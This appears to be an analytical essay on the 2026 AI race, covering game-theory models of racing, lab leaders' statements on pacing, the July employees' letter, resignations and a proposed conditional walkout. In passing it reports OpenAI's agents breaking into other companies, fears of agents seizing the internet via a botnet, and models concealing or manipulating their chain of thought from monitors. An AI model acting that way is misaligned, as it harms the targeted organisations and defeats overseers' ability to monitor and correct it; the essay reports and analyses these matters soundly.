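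safety level = μ / (*e* × *n*)

The safety level can't go above 1, so teams take every precaution if the formula gives 1 or more. The table shows the probability of disaster that the researchers' formulas give when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
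| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity raises the risk because it makes losing more painful. More teams usually raise it too, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so has less to lose by being reckless. But more teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and differences in skill matter a great deal. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

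Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities makes disaster more likely, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When all capabilities are public, the leading team is only as careful as its lead allows, so it takes almost no precautions if a rival is close behind.

The measure of control applies here too. Two teams with an enmity of 1 that know nothing about capabilities face a 50% risk. If only one team switched to complete safety, it would win only one race in eight, and the risk would fall to about 44%. If both switched, the risk would be zero. A team's caution protects people only if that team wins, and being cautious makes it less likely to win.

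### Where the models fit today's companies

Some of these assumptions fit the AI industry badly, but others fit fairly well. Only a few companies lead the industry, each would lose something by slowing down, and a large enough catastrophe at one would harm them all.

Armstrong and colleagues imagine a race with a finish line and a single winner. Askell and colleagues thought that AI companies might instead face an endless race to stay ahead, in which latecomers can benefit from the leader's research. In Gan's model, a lab with a one-year lead over two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one-third if all three are level. When being first brings less reward, a company gains less by racing while others hold back. This can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each company prefers to hold back if the others do.

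In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner can cause a disaster. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents show that a company can do damage without winning the race. Gan's assumption that any lab can cause a disaster is more realistic. Under that assumption, one lab's restraint is less effective because its rivals can still cause the catastrophe.

The race in the 2013 model also depends on leaders strongly disliking losing. If an insider thinks human extinction would be ten times as bad as a rival's success, her enmity is 0.1. If μ is 1 and teams know nothing about capabilities, even ten teams of people like her would choose complete safety, though three such teams that knew each other's capabilities would still face a 14% risk of catastrophe. People who take extinction seriously might therefore race because they think a rival's victory would be nearly as terrible, as Amodei's worry about leaving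 the wrong people in charge suggests. They might also race because they doubt that their own haste adds much danger, or because their companies answer to investors who weigh the outcomes differently. To get a worst case, Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit, but they don't believe this, and they warn that treating companies this way can make it true.

Some recent models allow a catastrophe to be worse than defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about two rival states, assumes that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both states may pause, both may race, the leader may pause while the other races, or they may face an assurance game, in which each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. The outcome depends on how bad the catastrophe would be, how far apart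 the states are and how much the winner gains. A race is most likely when the two are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe.

Fear of the outcome does not guarantee restraint, though. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of work. When the market is large enough, the companies race to build AGI even though they would expect success to leave them worse off. As in the 2013 model, dividing the industry among more companies raises the risk, but in this model it does so by shifting resources from safety to speed.

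### What changes when companies can respond to each other

Real companies can pause, watch their rivals and start again, but Gan's labs and the teams in the 2013 model cannot. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. There is no danger until the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, and after that a disaster could end both firms' profits.

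The result depends on how large that risk is. When it is low, the firms race, and pacing together forever is not an equilibrium. When it is high, pacing together is an equilibrium and a permanent race is not. In between, either can happen, depending on what the firms expect, much as in the assurance game. Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain.

One firm can't bring about the better result alone, because its rival must also slow down. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a small lead slows until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows too, both stay safe indefinitely. If the rival races whatever happens, the leader earns about 1.5% less than it would have by racing from the start. That small loss is enough to make a firm race if it cares only about profit.

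The labs in Gan's model, by contrast, race at a 75% risk of catastrophe. Each chooses one research level for the whole period, so none can reward a rival for holding back or punish it for rushing. Whether real companies are closer to these labs or to Fudenberg and Koh's firms depends largely on what the companies can find out about one another.

Companies often have more capable models internally than the ones they have released, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a rival can see a firm's progress. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build in secret, and the more tempting it becomes to cheat. The 2013 model, which found that information is dangerous, concerns a different kind of information. Learning that a rival is almost level can push a team to cut corners, whereas being able to see whether a rival has kept its word makes it safer to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh point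 out that outside evaluators who work inside the companies could provide the second kind. But if the risk is low enough, the firms in their model would race even if each could see everything the other did.

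## What do company leaders say about their power to slow down?

Whether companies can escape a race depends partly on what each would do if it trusted the others. Several AI company leaders discussed this publicly in 2026, and most said they would welcome a slower industry but could not slow it down alone.

### From Davos to the July letter

In January, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, discussed the pace of AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Hassabis said slightly slower progress would help society adapt but would require coordination. Amodei said he would also prefer a slower pace, but that geopolitical rivals made it impossible. If the United States stopped selling them advanced chips, he said, only competition between him and Hassabis would remain, and he was confident the two of them could work that out.

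That was a bold claim to collective control, because it treated the race between companies as something two chief executives could settle. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from the same month, Amodei wrote that dealing with AI's risks would take both voluntary action by companies and government action that binds everyone. Binding rules would also cover a company that ignored a deal between two others.

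Anthropic made a more specific request in June, in *When AI builds itself*. The company wrote that it was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. If this goes far enough, an AI system could design and build its own successor without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic said this had not happened and was not inevitable, but could happen before most institutions were ready.

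According to Axios, Anthropic then became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, though not for an immediate pause. The Next Web, in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, describes this as a request for a "verifiable" way to pause. Anthropic could already stop its own training, but it had no reliable way to confirm that others had stopped theirs.

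The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that the institutions it was asking for help can act quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares politics to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest. If he is right, governments could give companies collective control but do so too late.

Altman spoke about pacing AI development in July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies. He told reporters that he had discussed the need for it with White House officials and that it was "in everyone's interest". On a podcast, he said that AI developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. Neither remark, as Axios quotes it, mentions competitors. Axios itself concluded that no lab could risk slowing down alone. Altman's remarks are better evidence that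 he thought society was unprepared than that he felt unable to slow down because of Anthropic or Google.

Leaders also signed the July employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that competition discourages anyone from slowing alone. The Next Web lists Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Anthropic's statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, said that the world needs tools for pacing so that "society can prepare".

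Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied, "It is their company. They could just stop." He is right that each company could stop developing its own models, and the chief executives who signed are best placed to make that happen, but the letter was about the speed of the whole industry.

### Zuckerberg's objection

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected the alarm itself. On the day his chief scientist signed the letter, he told the *New York Times* that the rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", and that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". A few days earlier, Meta had joined Nvidia, Microsoft and others in backing, as a path to safety, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

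His objection has some merit, because if leaders exaggerate the danger, a system for slowing AI could leave a few companies and officials in charge of a technology that everyone else needs. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, later made a related complaint about Amodei's proposals. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he said Amodei spent pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the regulators who would have the power to stop it.

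However, a company gives up some control when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It cannot take the weights back if someone finds a dangerous use for them. Companies that agree to slow down also cannot easily hold people who already have a capable model to that agreement.

Commercial interest could explain either position. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term competitive threat to companies with closed models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Rules that made open models harder to release would protect those two companies, and a campaign for openness helps their challengers.

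Zuckerberg's case also complicates the explanation that race pressure makes insiders afraid. Meta competes in the same race, yet he publicly complains about predictions of doom instead of making them. He may think AI is safe at any speed, or he may be more confident than his rivals that he can handle it, but it isn't clear from his remarks which.

### OpenAI offers to slow down with others

On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", meaning that it would act alone to stop training larger models if it had to. He added that "broader interventions are required".

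Pachocki was less confident about controlling the models themselves. OpenAI has mainly checked them by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The company has tried not to train this reasoning directly, so that a model has less incentive to hide bad intentions there. He said OpenAI was becoming less able to rely on this method. Models' reasoning increasingly blends with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI has to supervise. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any of it out.

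Pachocki also said that around 2017 OpenAI sought far more computing power than it had planned, because its leaders believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier and "influence the impacts of AGI". He gave the same reason for its current focus on recursive self-improvement. But he said he did not think greatly accelerating AI research was the right thing for the research community to do collectively.

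Pachocki thinks OpenAI must stay near the front to have any influence over the outcome, and that staying there means pursuing a kind of research he would like everyone to approach more slowly. But he says the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against dangerous AI, an argument that would apply even to a company with no rivals.

Pachocki wants governments or international bodies to set safety standards that companies must meet before they scale further, possibly enforced by outside auditors. Until those standards exist, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will "become commonplace". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes a response from Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory third-party audits. If Bores is right, OpenAI was resisting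 a form of the control that its chief scientist says the industry lacks.

A second OpenAI post, published the same day, was more reassuring, saying that people at the company still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The Next Web noted the contrast in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, because the second post also announced that OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human work.

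Altman went further at a staff meeting that week. He told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs, according to two attendees cited in a *New York Times* report that The Irish Times republished. If he meant it, the race looks like an assurance game.

A company in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to make the same offer as Altman. In both of the two-lab games in the previous section, a lab does better when its rival slows down, whether or not it slows down itself. So even a lab that planned to race would gain by persuading its rival that it was willing to stop. Altman's offer would be better evidence of his intentions if it required him to give something up, for instance by letting outsiders check whether OpenAI was keeping its word.

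Antitrust law also makes it harder for the companies to act together. It generally forbids competitors to agree to limit competition, and a pact to build AI more slowly could look like such an agreement. Two people with knowledge of the matter told the *New York Times* that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to pause. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had already warned that this risk could deter labs even from joint safety testing and sharing information. Leaders who say that companies can't coordinate may therefore be referring to the law as well as to rivalry.

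### Amodei's September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. The models were so limited that studying them for signs of future danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal about how to build AI safely and what goes wrong when they don't.

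Two recent developments persuaded Amodei that the time had come. AI had advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worried that within six to twelve months a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He urged every leading company to behave as if the incident had happened to it.

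Both concerns are about people losing control of AI systems. Amodei cites competition as a reason for companies to respond together. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or America's lead. He doesn't say that a company is unable to slow down alone.

Admitting outside evaluators is the only one of the three steps described earlier that Anthropic can take alone. Amodei calls it the key to verifying any later promises. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that an outsider can't easily tell whether a data centre is training a new model or answering users' questions. An evaluator inside the company might be able to. But evaluators only observe and report, so this step wouldn't slow anyone down by itself.

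By Amodei's account, Anthropic has the least control over the steps that would most affect the industry's speed, because they need other people's consent. For an agreement between companies, he also wants a waiver from antitrust law. According to The American Conservative, he calls regulation of all the leading American companies "the most effective method of pacing", because it also covers companies that won't cooperate voluntarily.

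In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's worry is sincere but thinks his commercial ambitions come first. He writes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also doubts that evaluators can be independent. He argues that supervisors can do their job inside banks because governments put them there, whereas an evaluator who works in Anthropic's offices for much less pay than the staff around her may soon apply for a job there. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic later hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years.

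Karpf goes too far when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei has called for rules that bind unwilling companies. Karpf's point about the share sale is harder to answer. New shareholders will expect growth, so a company that could have delayed going public but didn't has some control over the pressure it is under.

Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose SpaceX also develops AI, all expressed support within days, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Such a concession could make Altman's earlier offer more credible. Musk replied "Dario is right", from which we can infer almost nothing about what he thinks he can control or would give up. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, describes Hassabis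 as more cautious than the other two. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, so Hassabis's endorsement didn't visibly slow its releases.

### The race to the top as a claim to control

Amodei writes more about what one company can achieve in his second essay, published on 30 November. Besides the influence recruits have on rivals, he describes two ways in which Anthropic's conduct can spread. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and when a company publishes detailed analyses of its risks, governments and the public can oversee the industry better. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because nobody directs it.

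The two-lab example in the previous section makes clear how much depends on this. There, one lab could lower the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if it slowed down alone, and the two could lower it by 12 points together. Suppose that the second lab follows the first with probability *r*. The first lab's expected control is then:

2 × (1 − *r*) + 12 × *r* = 2 + 10*r* percentage points

The lab controls 2 points if *r* is 0 and 7 if *r* is one-half. Amodei's claim that Anthropic can reduce risk for the whole industry implies that *r* is well above 0.

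He has some evidence when it comes to safety practices. Altman matched the promise on evaluators almost immediately, and the White House accord that several companies signed in September recommended similar measures. But thezvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators everything that "employee-like access" suggests, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. He also thinks applicants may praise a practice merely to fit in at Anthropic, and so mislead rivals about how much it matters to recruits.

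Amodei concedes that leading the field also speeds it up. A rival might adopt Anthropic's testing methods while spending more on computing power to catch up with it. Thezvi argues that Anthropic is inducing others to race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, as well as to the "top" on safety. He adds that the "top" is still nowhere near safe enough. Amodei says the race to the top works to some extent for companies that aren't in the lead, which weakens the case for accepting the extra speed.

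### Are Amodei's two essays consistent?

In September Amodei wrote that companies must slow down together. In November he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He wrote that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and that the right choices can make them very small. He has also asked Congress to restrain the builders, which may seem odd for the head of a leading lab who says that builders' choices determine the danger.

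But the two claims are compatible, because he is writing about different kinds of control. "The people who build it" are the staff of several companies, and the same sentence also includes "the societies that govern it". In terms of the fork described earlier, the November claim is that catastrophe is far less likely on the careful path than on the hasty one. The September claim is that no single company can put the whole industry on the careful path.

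Amodei's proposals in November fit this reading. He no longer relies mainly on setting an example, and writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists five measures he wants written into law: risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally; independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models; embedded evaluators; a waiting period before a powerful new model can help build its successor; and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further.

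Anthropic's waiting period suggests how far Amodei thinks one company can go alone. The company now keeps any new model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days. He may have wanted to try a short version first. But he also calls Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, which implies that Anthropic could lose its position if it waited much longer.

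Amodei's argument is weaker on whether a careful path exists. Thezvi complains that Amodei asserts that it does without arguing for it, and that he has to, because Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if good engineering and moderate caution can make AI safe. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". If nobody finds one, careful and careless builders could face similar odds of catastrophe, and their choices would matter less than Amodei says, though the choice to stop would still matter.

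Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so he denies having the power to do it and says he wouldn't use that power if he had it. He also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He is claiming control only over his own company, since its rivals could carry on.

The New Indian Express reports that the September essay included a full pause as the highest level of possible agreement with China. Thezvi therefore reads the November remark as being about American companies pausing while China continues. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. If Amodei said yes, his objection to pausing would be mainly about what others would do, but if he said no, he would be choosing to continue, and the race would be only part of his reason.

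### Too little control, or none?

The clearest statements divide control in much the same way.

| Speaker | What the speaker says a company can do | What it can't do alone | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki, September | Withhold further scaling of its own models | Make the wider industry safe | Mandatory safety standards, and voluntary slowdowns until they exist |
| Altman, September | Slow down alongside rivals | Not specified | Voluntary slowdowns until companies share safety standards |
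| Amodei, September | Admit outside evaluators | Limit the industry's pace | Agreements between companies, regulation and international coordination |
| Amodei, November | Delay its own training and influence rivals by example | Stop others from pursuing full recursive self-improvement | Legislation, including a compulsory waiting period |

These leaders say that one company has too little control over the industry's pace, and most believe that companies and governments together could have much more. None says that his company cannot pause its own training. Pachocki comes closest to admitting a deeper loss of control, but he is talking about how well OpenAI can monitor its models, which would be a problem even if OpenAI had no competitors.

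When leaders say they can't slow down alone, they usually mean that they would lose too much and achieve too little. That may be a good reason to keep going, but it is still a choice, and they have also chosen to raise money, release products and seek public investors.

These statements are weaker evidence of how much control the leaders feel they have, because incentives affect what they say in public, whatever they privately believe. A chief executive who blames competition can shift responsibility to rivals and argue for rules that suit his company. One who emphasises his own choices can reassure recruits and investors, and Amodei's strategy depends on people believing that careful builders make a difference.

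## What do employees say about their own power, alone and together?

A chief executive can delay a training run, but hardly any employee can. Employees can speak publicly, refuse some kinds of work or resign, either alone or together. Since July 2026 they have written a good deal about how little one company can do alone, but much less about their own lack of power as individuals.

### Who signed the July letter

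thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprints the whole text of the July letter, which is only a few sentences long. Its signatories write that society may need "the option to buy time" if AI starts to automate its own development. Besides competition, the obstacle they name is that the world has no tools for slowing everyone together, which is why they ask the US government to help build them.

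The signatories don't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" but do want to be able to have one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed even though he doesn't think the pace is dangerous yet.

On the first day, 28 July, 1,134 people signed, 267 of them anonymously. The table gives the numbers by employer, along with Andrew Trask's estimates of the share of each company's staff who had signed by that evening, as reproduced by thezvi.

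| Employer | Signatories in the first-day list | Estimated share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate |
| Others | 18 | No estimate |

The shares are rough because Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn. Google's share is especially doubtful, since he seems to have counted only DeepMind's staff, while the signatories include people from other parts of Google. Nearly half the signatories came from Anthropic, and thezvi noted that xAI, now part of SpaceX, was the one leading company conspicuously missing. By 2 August the number of signatories had reached 1,324, according to programmer Simon Willison's blog.

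Signing the letter carried less risk than most protests because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, as Axios reported. Nearly a quarter of the signatories still withheld their names. Some may have had managers who were less supportive of it than the chief executive, and others may dislike publicity.

The wording also let people with different worries sign the same text. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, complained that "address emerging risks" could mean either stopping models from breaking out of test environments or stopping them from wiping out humanity. Thezvi thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and worth it for the extra signatures. We can't tell from the total how many signatories expect a catastrophe.

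### What the signatories wrote

Seventy signatories, five of them anonymous, left public comments. The table sorts all 70 comments by content, and a comment can fall into more than one group.

| Group | What a comment must contain to count | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Race pressure | A statement that rivalry between companies or countries speeds up AI, makes it less careful or makes restraint harder | 18 |
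| Limits of one company or country | A statement that no single company or country can, or will, slow things down alone | 3 |
| Personal powerlessness | A statement that the writer personally can't affect the outcome | 0 |
| Confidence in joint action | A reason to expect that acting together can work, or an expression of optimism that it will | 6 |
| Doubt about joint action | A statement that acting together will be hard, is impossible at present or may fail | 7 |

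Another reader would classify some of these comments differently. Five more comments nearly fit the race pressure group. Hadfield, for example, writes that the pace of AI puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety, but he doesn't mention rivals. About half of the 70 call for some kind of cooperation, and these count as confident only if the writer gives some sign of expecting it to work, because people often ask for things they don't expect to get.

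The zero is the most interesting number, but it is easy to overinterpret, because people commenting on a request to the US government will naturally write about policy rather than their own jobs. Swante Scholz at Google comes closest to a personal complaint. He worries that his company is contributing to a race that makes catastrophe more likely, though he sounds implicated rather than helpless. By contrast, Mathieu Lariviere, a project manager at Meta, writes that "every individual has an impact".

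Some writers explain what they think signing achieves. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter to help establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thinks coordination will become possible once people in China, in the United States and at the labs can all see that the others want to slow down too.

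In an assurance game, a thousand public signatures are an easy way to raise each lab's confidence that its rivals will slow down too. They would do much less in a prisoner's dilemma, where each lab gains by racing even if it is confident that its rivals will slow down.

Employees who doubt joint action mostly doubt that it will come soon enough or work well enough. David Clyde, who works on pre-training at OpenAI, worries that the world may not negotiate a slowdown in time. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, expects pacing to be extremely difficult and thinks it could do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Alex Zhao at OpenAI thinks American labs could coordinate without much trouble, but fears that an arms race with China will lead to terrible risks.

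Clyde also writes that he feels "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic is "quite scared" of the pace, and an anonymous colleague is terrified by how unprepared society is. None of these three mentions competition, but Zhao and Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, connect their fears to an international race. Five people are too few to show which kind of fear is more common.

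### Why Jacob Coxon left

Coxon's name is on the July list. Six weeks later, on 8 September, he announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had been there for four months and left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, although he still has equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* reports that he had joined Anthropic partly because of its reputation for taking safety seriously.

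Coxon wrote that many of his former colleagues at OpenAI keep going because they "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". His former colleagues at Anthropic, he wrote, understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly.

In the "locked in" belief Coxon describes, employees have little control over whether someone builds superintelligence, but a lot of control over how safely it happens if their own company gets there first. If they thought it made no difference who won, they would have no reason to hurry. The letter's comments fit this description less neatly than one might expect. Nine of the 15 OpenAI employees who commented mention race pressure, compared with two of the 22 from Anthropic, or five if the near misses count. These are small numbers, and people who had just signed a sentence about competition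 had no need to repeat it.

Coxon thinks some of the pressure is exaggerated. He told Axios that there is sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead. If he is right, Anthropic's staff have more room to slow down than they believe. He also said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about the future because people under pressure to race end up cutting corners. Four months is a short time to judge a company, though his years at OpenAI gave him a comparison.

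Coxon did not conclude that insiders are helpless either. He asked his former colleagues whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or take the chance to call for different conditions. He rejected that excuse, which is the replaceability argument that refusing to do something changes nothing because someone else will do it. He was fairly hopeful about companies and wrote that the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American labs more viable. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he thought might require a temporary ban on improving models.

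His decision to leave was more emotional than calculated. "It was mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped," he said, according to The Irish Times.

### Colleagues who agree with him and stay

Evan Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct, but also wrote that he believes Anthropic "is trying its best", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His other complaint, that there is no plan for aligning superintelligence, is about the state of the science, and he doesn't blame competition for the lack of a plan.

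Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). But he also wrote that researchers can only nudge AI systems toward better behaviour and have no reliable way to align them.

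Marks added that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is accurate, it fits poorly with the idea that people fear AI because they control little, since senior staff have more say in what their company does. Senior staff may be more concerned because they know more about unreleased models, because they were already worried and joined early for that reason, or because they have learned how little their company's decisions matter to the industry. Marks was giving his impression, though, and offered no figures.

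Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of getting through this alive. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* quotes only that sentence, so any reading of it is a guess. No one can offer him that trade, though. He could give up his shares today, and if he keeps them, he presumably doesn't think giving them up would improve the odds by nearly that much. He may think his safety work helps more.

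An engineer who makes models more capable can't say the same. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, still does this work, but he wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training and that "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

Employees also create some of the pressure they complain about, because some of them want to beat rival companies too. Early in the week of Coxon's resignation, OpenAI researchers were celebrating what the company said was an internal model's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics. OpenAI had tried the problem after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had already solved one. According to Hindustan Times, researchers phoned each other and posted about the result on the company's messaging system.

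### From group chats to organising

Employees had resigned over safety before. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a letter warning of a world "in peril", according to Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. Coxon's case was unusual because senior colleagues who were staying agreed with him in public.

Employees had already discussed how to raise the alarm in encrypted chats and at private dinners, according to a *New York Times* report reprinted in the Irish Times and based on interviews with a dozen employees at several companies. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote. After the July break-ins, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had met to discuss what to do, and many agreed that the industry was building AI too fast. After Coxon's post, some urged their top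 executives to pause development.

Speaking up may have been easier once others had done it. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, said people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist or extreme. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called for companies to slow down that week, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would "kill us all". Both had signed the July letter, so their views were not new.

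It's hard to know whether the employees changed anything. Altman made his offer to slow down alongside rivals that same week, and Amodei published his first essay on pacing four days after Coxon's post. The timing is consistent with both men responding to their staff, but Amodei gave a different explanation for his change of mind, and both also had reasons to reassure investors and politicians. On the day Coxon's post appeared, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model.

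Two days after Coxon's post, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. She wrote that people at AI companies might be wondering whether to leave too, and encouraged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". The group wants to help workers act together to "hold a company to its safety commitments".

This aim requires less of an employee than slowing the whole industry does. A company that has promised to test a model before releasing it can keep that promise without its rivals' agreement, and staff may be the first to know if it doesn't. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that while governments didn't oversee the companies, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". They said confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking,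 The Hill reported.

How much such a group could achieve depends on how many companies it reaches. If it holds one employer to its promises, that employer's models may become safer. But as in the two-lab example, most of the benefit also depends on the other lab's restraint, so staff would need similar influence there.

### A walkout that starts only if enough people join

A proposal from May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, would give staff that kind of influence at several companies at once. Its author suspects that many researchers keep working on technology that worries them partly because they feel powerless to change its course alone. Under the proposed pledge, if at least *N* employees at each leading company sign, everyone who signed would stop working on making AI more capable for at least *K* months.

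The author has not chosen *N* or *K* and suggests first surveying employees to find out which versions they would accept. A secure website would then collect pledges, check where each person works and publish running totals without naming the companies. It would release people's names only once every company had reached the threshold. Signatories could then take leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work but do only safety projects.

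Invented numbers can explain why the condition matters. Suppose an engineer would gain 30 from a joint halt that she took part in and would lose 10 if she walked out and too few people followed. If the chance that enough others join is π, then walking out with no guarantee is worth

30π − 10(1 − π) = 40π − 10

A researcher should walk out without the pledge only if she thinks the chance, π, that enough others will join her is above 25%. Under the pledge, nobody walks out unless enough people have signed, so she never takes the loss of 10 from a failed walkout. Signing is worth 30π, which is positive however small the chance, so even a researcher who feels powerless could reasonably sign.

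But the pledge doesn't remove the temptation to leave the sacrifice to others. If a halt makes the world safer, an engineer who never signed benefits too, and she keeps her salary. Her signature changes the result only if her company would otherwise fall just short of *N*. Like the assurance game, the scheme works best among people who would rather take part than benefit without joining.

The threshold is also hard to reach because it applies to each company separately. The author's initial list has seven: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each independently had a 70% chance of reaching *N*, the chance of all seven succeeding would be only about 8%, compared with about 34% for three companies. Success at one company would probably improve the odds by encouraging people elsewhere. But hardly anyone from xAI signed the July letter, even though signing it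 required almost no sacrifice.

A walkout could cost them a great deal. The author lists several obstacles:

- The website would have to verify that people work where they say they do without alerting their employers, and the author doubts that anyone can do this with no risk.
- Employers might dismiss those who walk out, and some people can't afford to lose several months' pay.
- Workers in the United States on visas such as the H-1B would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs.
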